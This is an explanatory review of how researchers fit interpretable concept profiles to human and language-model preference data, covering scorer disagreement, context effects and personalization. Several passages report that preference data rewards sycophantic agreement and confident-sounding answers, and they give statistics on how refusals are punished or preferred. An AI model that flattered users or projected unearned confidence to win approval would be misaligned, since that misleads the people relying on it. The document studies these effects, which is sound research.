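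Calderon and colleagues report that accuracy and factuality are among the top concepts for GPT-4o but have no weight for people, whose choices depend more on clarity, authority and confidence. Their method predicts 80.0% of GPT-4o's choices but only 65.5% of people's, so we would expect the human coefficients to be smaller throughout, and their L1 penalty sets the smallest coefficients to zero. The order of concepts within each profile is therefore better evidence of a real difference between people and GPT-4o than the zeros are.

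Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lower it on HH-RLHF. Noise from careless choices can shrink a coefficient but can't reverse its sign, so something else must explain the difference, such as who is choosing or what they have asked.

### The prompt and the other answer

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasize sustainability and eco-friendly options win only about a third of their comparisons with answers of the same length that don't, a win-rate change of −34 points. This result alone doesn't show that the annotators are indifferent to the environment.

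Movva and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. About 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political center or on the left, and in the examples the researchers read, sustainability had little to do with the prompt. The first reason is weak because the 75% includes centrists, and people's politics don't show what they want from travel advice. The second is more convincing because the model that wrote the answers was told to express diverse values, which would encourage it to bring up sustainability even when nobody asked.

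A coefficient is an average over the prompts in the dataset. Suppose sustainability adds 0.5 to the log-odds on the tenth of prompts where it is relevant and subtracts 1 on the rest. Its overall coefficient is about −0.83. That is correct for the dataset as a whole, but it has the wrong sign for someone who asks how to travel with a smaller carbon footprint. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could make the same mistake on prompts where sustainability matters.

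Adding an interaction between the concept and its relevance to the prompt fixes this. Calderon and colleagues use a simpler method, setting irrelevant differences to 0. That would remove the misleading −1 from the sustainability coefficient, but the profile would not show that people dislike the topic when it is out of place.

What people weigh can also depend on the options in front of them. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) illustrates this with a diner who compares restaurants by price, service speed and wine selection, on scales where 0 is average. The diner's usual coefficients are −1, 1 and 1.

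| | Price | Speed | Wine | Score with usual coefficients | Score with adjusted coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak Deluxe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Château Caviar | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 3 |

With the usual coefficients, the diner picks Steak Deluxe 88% of the time. But when every option is expensive, the diner may stop caring about speed and care more about wine. The model that Tomlinson and Benson propose, the linear context logit, allows for this by letting each coefficient depend on the average features of the options:

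coefficient of wine = usual coefficient + k × (average price of the options) + …

Here k is 1 for wine and −1 for speed, and the average price is 1, so the adjusted coefficients are −1, 0 and 2. The same diner now picks Château Caviar 88% of the time.

In real data, Tomlinson and Benson found that people who were offered oilier sushi showed more aversion to oiliness, and that people picked more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had more stars. They stress that these are correlations. People who search for luxury hotels, for example, see hotels with more stars and would probably have paid more anyway.

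The model lets every concept affect the coefficient of every other. It has 210 parameters for 14 concepts and 1,056 for 32, so a penalty is advisable. Fitting the model also requires the scores for each text, not only the differences between them.

When people choose between only two texts, part of what the model measures is ambiguous. Suppose the coefficient for headings is 1 minus 0.2 times the average number of headings in the pair. Two headings against none then gives log-odds of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and four against two gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. We get the same numbers if each text with n headings scores n − 0.1n², whatever it is compared with. So we can't tell from pairwise choices whether the competing text changed how much the person values headings or each additional heading is worth less to them than the last.

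### A different scorer, a different profile

The examples so far assume that the concept scores are correct. Suppose instead that people do like formatted text, with a true coefficient of 1, but the scorer names the wrong text as the more formatted one in 20% of pairs. The text labeled "formatted" then wins 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% = 63.9% of the time. The calculation is the same as in the first example, so the fitted coefficient is again 0.57, but here it is too low rather than too high. If a correlated concept is scored more accurately, its coefficient absorbs some of the missing effect of formatting. This will often happen with length, which a computer can count exactly.

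Go and colleagues published coefficients for HH-RLHF based on two scorers, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL. Seven of the 14 concepts show the range of agreement:

| Concept | Scores from GPT-3.5 | Scores from Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
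| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |

The rank correlation between the full lists of coefficients from GPT-3.5's scores and Flan-T5's scores is only 0.27, although it rises to 0.71 without helpfulness, attention to context and readability. Go and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the order of the coefficients as generally consistent, except for a few concepts. The people behind HH-RLHF seem to want helpful, readable answers when GPT-3.5 does the scoring, but they seem to care most about context and slightly dislike readability when Flan-T5 does it.

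Overlap between the concepts probably explains much of this. If Flan-T5's ratings for "attention to context" mostly reflect how good the answer is overall, the fitted model will give that concept the weight it gives helpfulness when GPT-3.5 scores the texts. It is safer to score the texts with at least two models and rely only on the coefficients that agree, which here are those for detail, factual accuracy and specificity.

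Concepts defined as directions in an embedding space raise the same difficulty. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that differ in a single concept, such as one confident and one hesitant answer, and averaged the differences between the paired embeddings to get a direction for that concept. They did this twice for each of six concepts, using the same instructions but a different model to write the answers, and measured the cosine between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite.

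| Concept | Cosine between the two writers' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

The two writers' pairs gave different directions, and random error does not explain the difference. When the researchers split one writer's pairs into halves and computed a direction from each, the cosines between the two directions were between 0.85 and 0.99. For repetition, the two writers' directions point partly opposite ways, although the texts from both looked correct on inspection.

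The researchers wanted to use these directions to interpret a reward model, by checking which concepts lined up with the direction that best predicted people's choices. The cosines were mostly between 0.03 and 0.08 in absolute value. When a second model wrote the texts, the order of the concepts stayed the same, but diversity no longer stood out from random directions. The researchers recommend reporting which model wrote the texts or averaging over several models. Wojtowicz and colleagues get their directions from a model's comparisons of existing texts, so the result doesn't apply directly to their work. Repeating their procedure with a second model as the judge would show whether it has the same problem.

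### Matching the choices without matching the process

In the 1950s, researchers asked clinicians to judge patients from test scores and found that a sum of the scores with fitted weights reproduced many of the judgments. Paul Hoffman argued in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) that such a sum may still poorly describe how the clinician thinks. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

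Suppose a person always picks the more detailed answer and looks at formatting only when both answers are equally detailed. If all the differences in detail and formatting are −1, 0 or 1, a weighted sum with a weight of 2 for detail and 1 for formatting picks the same answer every time. These weights imply that three units of formatting would outweigh one unit of detail, but for this person no amount of formatting would. We could discover this by showing them pairs with larger differences in formatting, but not by analyzing the original pairs.

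In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson cast doubt on the obvious alternative to fitting coefficients, which is to ask people how they decided. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. This weakens any check of coefficients against people's written reasons, because the reasons may be wrong when the two disagree.

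*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) directly compares fitted weights with stated reasons, using language models instead of people as the choosers. In one example, a model chooses between two drugs that are low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, then names the attribute that mattered most. Because the researchers designed the options, they knew every attribute and needed no scorer. They fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on another 100. For each test problem, they multiplied each attribute's coefficient by the difference between the two options on that attribute. They call the attribute with the largest product in favor of the predicted option the driver of the choice.

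Across four families of models and three subjects (drugs, public policy and software), the regression predicted 80.4% of the test choices. Yet the attribute the model named had the largest fitted contribution in only 61.0% of cases. Some mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. The mismatch rate was 42% in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest and 11% where they were furthest apart.

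To find out which account was better, Freedman and Toni removed either the named attribute or the fitted driver from the options in 314 cases where the two differed. Removing the fitted driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. The models don't always repeat their choices even when nothing important changes, so part of both figures is noise, but the gap is large. Freedman and Toni also replaced durability with "packaging symmetry", which should not matter to a patient. The regression picked it as the driver in at most 1.6% of cases.

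So fitted weights can be a better guide to a choice than the chooser's own explanation. But these conditions were favorable, because only four known attributes could influence the choice. A choice between chatbot answers can depend on many attributes, not all of them known. People may also differ from language models in how well they know their own reasons.

### Changing the texts

If a concept affects choices, changing it in a text should change how often the text wins. Calderon and colleagues ran a version of this test on two language models that act as judges and on the reward model QRM. For each judge and subject area, they took the four concepts with the largest coefficients. They had another language model answer 400 new questions three times: once with no instructions, once with instructions to consider those four concepts, and once with instructions to consider four random concepts.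 The judge compared each guided answer with the plain one. The table counts a tie as half a win.

| Judge | Writer | Wins with top concepts | Wins with random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.4% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 68.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.4% | 45.8% |
| QRM | GPT-4o mini | 55.1% | 44.1% |
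| QRM | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.1% | 36.0% |

The top concepts beat the random ones by 10 to 21 points in every row, so the coefficients contain information about what sways these judges. In the last row, though, the guided answers did no better than the plain ones. The random concepts are also a weak comparison, because some may fit the question poorly and make the answer worse. That would explain why answers guided by them often lost to plain ones. The test also can't confirm any single coefficient, because the writer produced a new answer with four concepts in mind, which changed many things at once.

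A second test used coefficients fitted to human choices. Calderon and colleagues treated a pair as a tie if a language model's verdict depended on the order of the answers. To break the ties, they asked a judge which answer better matched four concepts. On average across the ten combinations of judge and set of ties that they published, random concepts raised agreement with people by 3.2 percentage points, the judge's own top concepts by 4.1, and people's top concepts by 5.0. The concepts whose human coefficient most exceeded the judge's raised agreement the most, by 6.7 points.

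We would expect that order if the human coefficients carry real information. But the test only measures improvement in predicting choices that people had already made, and a concept that merely correlates with the true cause could produce that improvement.

A causal test with people would use two versions of the same answer, one with headings and one without, and randomly assign which version each person compares with a fixed competitor. Random assignment would prevent the headings from being systematically correlated with the person, the prompt or the chatbot. Market researchers do something similar when they invent products for conjoint studies. Changing only one feature is harder with texts. A warmer version is often longer too, so researchers would need to score both versions on the other concepts and discard pairs in which those scores differ too much. If the experiment varies several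 concepts independently, researchers can use the same choices to estimate the effect of each.

### Causes that people don't value

Even a perfect experiment would measure what influences people's choices, which is not always what they value. The position of the stockings influenced the shoppers' choices, and Arena's visitors favor the answer on the left in some battles, but people wouldn't say they value an item's position.

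A coefficient on confidence is harder to interpret. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024) that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. So a person may pick the confident answer because they want a correct one and take confidence as a sign of correctness. The regression then gives confidence a large coefficient and accuracy a small one or none, which is the pattern Calderon and colleagues found. They similarly suggest that people without expertise favor answers that sound knowledgeable but are less able to check their accuracy.

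If this is right, a chatbot that becomes more confident without becoming more accurate would win more comparisons and serve people worse. One could test the explanation by marking the errors in both answers before people choose. If the coefficient for confidence falls sharply, people were using confidence as a clue to accuracy, and if the coefficient hardly changes, they like confidence for its own sake.

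## What profiles show about human feedback

The first researchers to fit profiles to human feedback suspected that people's choices might encourage chatbots to flatter users or to sound surer than they should, so they picked concepts that would show whether this was happening. Later researchers compared whole datasets using concepts that nobody had chosen in advance.

### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether preference data encourages chatbots to be sycophantic, for instance by praising a weak argument because the user wrote it. They drew 15,000 random pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Claude 2 brainstormed concepts for comparing the answers, and the researchers merged similar ones. GPT-4 then answered 24 questions about each pair, such as which answer was more truthful, funnier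 or more authoritative, and could call the two equal. One question covered agreement with the user's stated beliefs and another covered implied beliefs. The regression used to predict people's choices from GPT-4's judgments couldn't reliably separate the effects of these two, so the researchers reported them combined.

They used Bayesian logistic regression with a prior assumption that most coefficients are close to zero, which works much like an L1 penalty. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. The strongest concepts changed the chance of being chosen by about 6 percentage points, so an answer that leads on one concept and ties on the rest wins at most about 56% of the time. This is a win-rate change of 12 points, close to the 14 points that Movva and colleagues later found for the strongest concepts on HH-RLHF.

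Agreement with the user was one of the strongest concepts, although truthfulness also helped. Agreement stayed near the top when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time or removed other concepts, but authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher. Agreement ranks high partly because it is the sum of two effects, while every other concept has only one.

Agreement is often the right response, such as when a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore returns to the question with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. On Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and many pairs were tied. The difference varied in size between datasets and was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Human feedback seems to contain some pressure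 to agree, but this is much weaker than a general taste for flattery.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people would choose a falsehood over a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two answers to a user who believed one of them. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other persuasively defended the mistake. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so the experiment shows that a well-written falsehood can fool people, but not that people enjoy hearing their own views repeated.

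### Confidence, refusals and errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) fitted a regression to quality ratings instead of choices. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) from 1 to 5. Another group marked whether each text had any of ten kinds of error. Each coefficient is the expected drop in rating when that error is present. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information from the prompt lowered them much less. Four kinds of error, including harmfulness, had coefficients of zero, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so this is weak evidence that they don't affect ratings.

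The low weight on factual errors may partly reflect how hard they are to spot. Annotators agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and noise in a score shrinks its coefficient. Annotators also found it hard to judge one kind of error at a time. When Hosking and colleagues included texts written for a different prompt, annotators marked them as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

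In their experiment with assertive and cautious texts, the researchers themselves checked a sample for factual errors. Crowdworkers missed more errors in the assertive texts. They also reported more errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but the researchers had found fewer there. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality (0.68), though this may be partly because good answers strike people as more assertive.

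In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a longer list of 29 concepts and real conversations from Arena. They sorted 5,240 pairs into unsafe requests and ten other scenarios, such as advice, code and creative writing. GPT-4-Turbo scored the answers on nearly all the concepts. The researchers reduced each comparison to +1, 0 or −1 and fitted a Bayesian regression like Sharma's to each scenario separately. They did the same for the choices of 32 language models.

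People's preferences varied with the scenario. For advice, they most preferred rich information, length and good formatting, and for creative writing, novelty, freedom from severe errors and meeting the user's constraints. When the user had expressed an opinion, they most preferred responses that supported it, which agrees with Sharma's result. Admitting limits was among the three least preferred concepts in all nine groups of prompts for which the main results list those three.

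Harmlessness was in the bottom three in seven of those nine groups. For ordinary questions this means little, because two answers to a question about cooking, for example, rarely differ in harmlessness, and the prior keeps the coefficients of such concepts near zero. But harmlessness was also in the bottom three for unsafe requests, where answers do differ in how harmless they are.

Li and colleagues also concluded that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced language models are. The table shows the average chance that an answer is chosen when it does better on one kind of error and ties on everything else.

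| | Minor errors | Moderate errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.1% | 58.0% | 76.2% |
| Highest of the other 31 models | 50.5% | 55.7% | 65.3% |

People do care about severe errors. Freedom from them was among the top three concepts in seven of the nine groups. GPT-4-Turbo is the only model in the table whose coefficient for this concept is far above people's. It may be better at finding errors, but it also supplied the error scores. If it detects an error that isn't there, it will both record the error and choose the other answer, which inflates its coefficient. The researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85.1% of the errors it had detected, so false detections could account for some of the gap but probably not all of it.

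### Seven datasets compared

Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts in each dataset, so they did not have to guess in advance which ones would matter. The table gives some of the strongest or most informative results. The win-rate changes are for answers of the same length, and prevalence is the share of pairs in which the concept is active.

| Dataset | Concept | Win-rate change | Prevalence |
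|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 points | 45% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Direct, concrete suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences | +44 | 23% |
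| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% |

Two preferences recur across the datasets. People choose answers that address the question directly, and they choose structured formatting over plain paragraphs. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset.

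On Arena, an answer that refuses wins only about 34.5% of the time against one of the same length that doesn't. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest activations and found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the other answer, even when it was sexual or harmful. (The researchers later reversed the labels of such pairs to train a safer reward model.)

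Avoiding sexual descriptions had a win-rate change of −14 points on Arena, and this hardly changed when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. But the concept "produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing" had a change of only +1 point. These results are hard to reconcile, so at least one of the names probably doesn't fully describe what its unit measures. The evidence that Arena's visitors dislike refusals is therefore stronger than the evidence that they favor explicit content.

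The results on uncertainty need similar care. Besides the −14 points on HH-RLHF, a cautious, noncommittal framing is associated with −21 points on Arena, and expressing uncertainty instead of answering with −10 points on PRISM. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid all uncertainty.

But these concepts mix expressing uncertainty with leaving the question unanswered. People seem not to mind a qualified answer if it is still useful. On Community Alignment, making a recommendation depend on the user's preferences and circumstances changes the win rate by just +1. PRISM's participants disliked answers that asserted definitive opinions (−8) and preferred a neutral, formal tone without partisan language (+9). They also disliked answers that declined to take any position, so Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted the model to engage, but with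 balance.

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) supports the idea that people accept qualified answers. In a Bayesian regression predicting which answer a person scored highest, the coefficient for reasoning and nuance is 1.04 (standard error 0.09), so one more unit multiplies the odds of the top score by about 2.8. People probably dislike not getting an answer more than they dislike an admission of doubt.

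### Concepts that help in one dataset and hurt in another

To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues used the 12 general concepts that GPT-5 mini scored in each of them. The flippant jokes that help on Reddit and Arena but hurt on HH-RLHF are one example of a change of sign. There are others:

- An informal, expressive tone helped strongly on Arena, but on PRISM it had the largest effect of any of the 12 concepts, and that effect was negative.
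- A critical stance that stresses harms and negative consequences helped on Reddit and hurt on Community Alignment.

Refusals show a similar split. Arena's visitors punish them, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF prefer them to engaging with violent or illegal requests.

These differences may come from the settings as well as from the groups of people. On Reddit, people wrote the answers and passing readers voted on them. Those readers may upvote a joke because it entertains them, even if it doesn't help the person who asked. PRISM's participants discussed contested subjects, where a joke is more likely to offend. The same person might well enjoy jokes on Reddit and dislike them in a conversation about abortion. To separate these causes, researchers would need the same people to judge the same kinds of answers in both settings.

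Whatever their cause, the reversals matter to developers, who commonly train on mixtures of datasets. Suppose a joke adds 0.4 to the log-odds that a text is chosen in one dataset and subtracts 0.4 in another. If the datasets have equal numbers of pairs, a single coefficient fitted to the mixture is 0, which is wrong for both. If the first has three times as many pairs, the coefficient is about 0.2, so the larger dataset determines whether the model learns to favor jokes.

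An opaque reward model can also use the prompt, so it may learn to score jokes higher when the prompt looks like a Reddit post. Its scores for responses to a new prompt would then depend on which dataset the prompt resembles. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or influence a model in unexpected ways, though they did not test this by training on such a mixture. They recommend examining the conflicts before training.

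### People and language models as judges

When results differ between datasets, the cause could be the texts or the judges. Calderon and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their regression to choices that people and language models made on the same pairs, from eight subject areas. Both gave high weight to expertise and depth of knowledge. Accuracy and factuality had weight for GPT-4o but not for people, who relied more on clarity, authority and confidence. Calderon and colleagues attribute this to people's difficulty in checking the content, and Hosking's experiment with assertive texts supports that explanation.

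Another possible explanation is that the pairs hardly differed in accuracy. Five of the eight collections come from Reddit, and the researchers kept a pair only if the two comments were similar in length and the winner had at least 15 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. Two popular suggestions for a weekend in Rome may both be accurate. If most pairs are like this, researchers can't measure a preference for accuracy from these collections.

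This explanation can't be right as it stands. GPT-4o chose between the same texts, and the accuracy scores did predict its choices, so many pairs must have differed in those scores. But the scores came from Gemini, so they measure how accurate a comment looks to a language model. If GPT-4o assesses accuracy much as Gemini does, its choices will match the scores even where the scores are wrong. A Reddit user who knows that a recommended restaurant has closed may choose the comment that is actually accurate and still seem, in the regression, to ignore accuracy.

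The weights on expertise, authority and depth of knowledge may also partly reflect people's concern for accuracy. These concepts overlap with accuracy, and an L1 penalty tends to keep one of several overlapping concepts and set the others to zero. Li's finding that people avoid severe errors is another reason to doubt that they give accuracy no weight. Researchers could test this better than either profile does by fact-checking both texts in a sample of pairs and using the results as concept scores.

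Wedgwood and colleagues compared people with newer models on a mixture of Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM. The models agreed with people on roughly 70% of the pairs, and most of the differences they highlight are modest:

- For fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests, the win-rate changes of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about six points lower than people's.
- All three models favored concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned slightly the other way.
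- All the judges disliked answers framed around personal growth and resilience instead of emotions and empathy, but people's win-rate change was at least seven points higher than the models'.
- GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did.

They report much larger differences on Reddit. In advice about academic life, for example, people supposedly prefer short, informal comments and GPT-5.1 prefers long, formal ones. These results are doubtful because the Reddit labels may be reversed. Correcting a reversal would raise GPT-5.1's agreement with Reddit users from about 30% to about 70%, the same as on the other datasets. In Calderon's study, where most of the pairs also came from Reddit, language models agreed with people about 63% to 66% of the time. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that Reddit users in the legal forum gave high ratings to automated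 replies that point to other resources, which seems odd for an advice forum. Until someone checks the labels, it is safer not to rely on the Reddit comparison.

A language model that judges texts much as people do may still emphasize different qualities when it writes. Oh and colleagues ranked concepts by their influence on people's choices in three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering questions about academic life, and answering questions from documents. They then ranked the same concepts for eight language models, both when the models chose between existing texts and when they wrote answers meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5. They based the writing rankings on what changed as the intended score rose. The highest correlation between a model's ranking and people's was 0.822 for judging and 0.289 for writing.

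Length accounts for part of the gap. In the summarization task, people cared most about whether a summary kept the intent and formality of the original, and they disliked words that weren't in the original. When GPT-4o wrote summaries aimed at higher scores, it almost always made them longer (0.978 on a scale where 1 means always) and added more new words. Asking a model to write a bad answer on purpose is artificial, so the low correlation may exaggerate the problem. Still, Oh and colleagues brought the models' writing closer to people's priorities by giving the models feedback from models acting as judges.

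## Profiles of individual people

Profiles of whole datasets are based on thousands of choices, but a person who wants a chatbot to suit their own tastes will make far fewer. In two experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, each participant made 20 choices, from which the researchers estimated ten coefficients.

### Twenty choices and ten coefficients

If formatting has a coefficient of 0.6 for one person and differs by one unit in all 20 pairs, the standard error is about 0.47. The 95% interval then runs from −0.3 to 1.5, which corresponds to a win rate between 42% and 82%. With 10,000 pairs from a group, the standard error would be 0.02. Real estimates are less precise than these because most concepts differ in only some of the pairs and overlap with other concepts.

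Ten coefficients can also fit random choices. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that if someone tossed a coin for each of 20 pairs, there would be a 50% chance that some list of ten coefficients reproduced every choice. (This assumes that the difference vectors don't line up in any special way.) A perfect fit to one person's 20 choices is very weak evidence for the profile, so researchers have to test it on choices they left out of the fit.

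Wojtowicz and colleagues also simulated people who cared strongly about two or three of the ten concepts and not at all about the rest. The simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with some noise. Even so, a model fitted to 19 of a simulated person's choices predicted the remaining one correctly only 56% to 65% of the time.

### Starting from the group's coefficients

Before a person has made any choices, our best guess is that they are like everyone else. A prior turns this guess into a penalty. Let g be the group's coefficient for a concept and τ the spread, meaning the standard deviation of people's true coefficients around g. The person's coefficients w are those that minimize

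sum of the losses on the person's pairs + sum over concepts of (w − g)² / (2τ²)

The second term is an L2 penalty that pulls each coefficient towards the group's value rather than towards zero. The first term grows with every choice and the penalty doesn't, so the penalty dominates at first and matters less as choices accumulate.

For example, suppose the group's coefficient g is −0.37 for prose over lists, which means the group prefers lists. One person picks the prose answer in three quarters of the pairs where the two answers differ by one unit. Fitting only this person's choices gives a coefficient of 1.10, regardless of how many choices they made.

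| Pairs from this person | Estimate if τ = 0.42 | Estimate if τ = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| 8 | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 800 | 1.05 | 0.93 |

After eight pairs, the model with the wider spread shows no clear preference for this person, while the other still predicts that they prefer lists. A prior improves predictions on average by pulling estimates toward what is typical, which makes unusual people look more ordinary than they are. This error takes more choices to correct when τ is small, so readers of a profile should know how many choices it is based on.

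### How much people differ

Estimating how much individual preferences vary requires data on many people. For Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues fitted a random-slopes model, in which each annotator has their own coefficient for a concept and the coefficients follow a bell curve around the group's average. They first fitted a separate regression for each annotator with at least 200 annotations. Sampling error makes the resulting coefficients vary more than people's tastes do, so they then subtracted the variance due to this error. If the fitted coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.52 and a typical standard error of 0.30, the true standard deviation would be √(0.52² − 0.30²), or about 0.42.

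The table shows the five concepts with the largest spreads and one of the two with the smallest. The last column is the share of the bell curve on the opposite side of zero from the average.

| Concept | Average coefficient | Spread | Implied share who go against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of an itemized list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
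| Concrete suggestions without ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| No mention of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

People differ most, by a wide margin, on whether they prefer prose or lists. Movva and colleagues report that an estimated 18% of annotators prefer prose. (The 19% in the table comes from rounded figures.) They seem to have calculated this from the bell curve rather than by counting annotators, so it could be off if people fall into two distinct groups. The ranking of concepts by how much people differ on them looks more reliable. When the researchers split the annotators in half and estimated the spreads in each half, the rank correlation across 31 concepts was 0.77.

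The spread is a better measure of disagreement than the share of people on each side. In the last row, for example, annotators are almost evenly divided about food, but it matters to hardly any of them.

Some of the variation between people is demographic. Preferences for prose or lists vary with age, education and gender, and preferences about sustainability vary with country and politics. Movva and colleagues tested whether such differences exist, but their tests don't show how large they are, so a model that knew only someone's age and gender might still get that person's formatting preference wrong.

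### Personalizing style but not politics

Movva and colleagues next tested whether a single personal coefficient would improve predictions. They fitted a group model to annotators with fewer than 100 annotations. For each annotator with 100 or more, they kept the group's coefficients but added a personal offset to the one for prose and lists. They estimated this offset from 1 to 16 of the annotator's conversations, using the spread as the prior, and then predicted the annotator's choices in the remaining conversations.

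The gain in AUC grew with the number of conversations and reached 1.1% with 16 conversations. That is roughly 0.01 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and the confidence interval excludes zero. We shouldn't expect much more from one concept that is active in only 16% of pairs, since even a perfect personal coefficient would leave most predictions unchanged.

The researchers consider this restraint an advantage. A model that personalizes everything may learn to give conservatives and progressives answers that match their politics, which could put them in echo chambers. It may also favor what people click on over what they say they want. With named concepts, a developer can decide in advance which coefficients may vary from person to person. For example, the developer could let a chatbot learn whether someone likes bullet points, which few people would object to, but not learn their politics.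 An opaque personalized model might predict choices better, but developers couldn't restrict what it learns in this way.

A unit's short name doesn't cover everything the unit responds to, so a "style" coefficient may partly reflect content. The evidence is reassuring for the preference for prose or lists, which is not among the five that varied significantly with annotators' politics.

If a developer chooses not to personalize a concept, the model applies the group's coefficient to everyone, so it still isn't neutral about that concept. For sustainability the coefficient is −0.28, so the tenth of annotators who probably like the topic would get answers that avoid it. To be neutral on a political concept, a developer would have to set its coefficient to zero for everyone, which would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

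### Asking people to correct the model

A prior can also come from the person. If the model's guess is that someone picked an action movie over a quiet drama because they love action, the person can correct it by explaining that they chose the movie for the jokes. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments.

In the first, 450 people read pairs of actions in everyday moral dilemmas and answered "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" In the second, 449 people chose between movies from a set of 100 and answered "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" The researchers had already obtained ten named concepts for each subject from a language model, such as privacy and tradition for the dilemmas, and humor and suspense for the movies. Each session had the same parts:

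1. Participants practiced on five pairs to get used to the concepts.
2. They made 20 choices. Depending on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned them, they saw only the options, or also three proposed inferences after each choice.
3. They compared two profiles of themselves from two different models. Each profile listed the concepts with the five highest and five lowest coefficients.
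4. They rated one prediction from each model, where possible on pairs about which the models disagreed.

The inferences covered the three concepts on which the two options differed most, relative to each concept's range. The program proposed a level for each concept based on how the chosen option differed from the other. For movies, the levels were "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love". One group could only keep or remove each inference, while another could change the level, for instance from "love" to "indifferent".

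Each level stands for a number. Suppose "love" counts as 2 and a removed inference as 0. Someone who sees "You love action intensity" after four choices, keeps it twice and removes it twice gets an average of 1 for action. The ten averages, rescaled to the same overall size as the coefficients from the choices alone, form a list m. The final coefficients w minimize

sum of the losses + (λ/2) × (sum of w²) + (μ/2) × (sum of (w − m)²)

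The last term works like the group prior, except that it pulls the estimate towards what the person said. The number μ sets how much weight these statements get relative to the choices.

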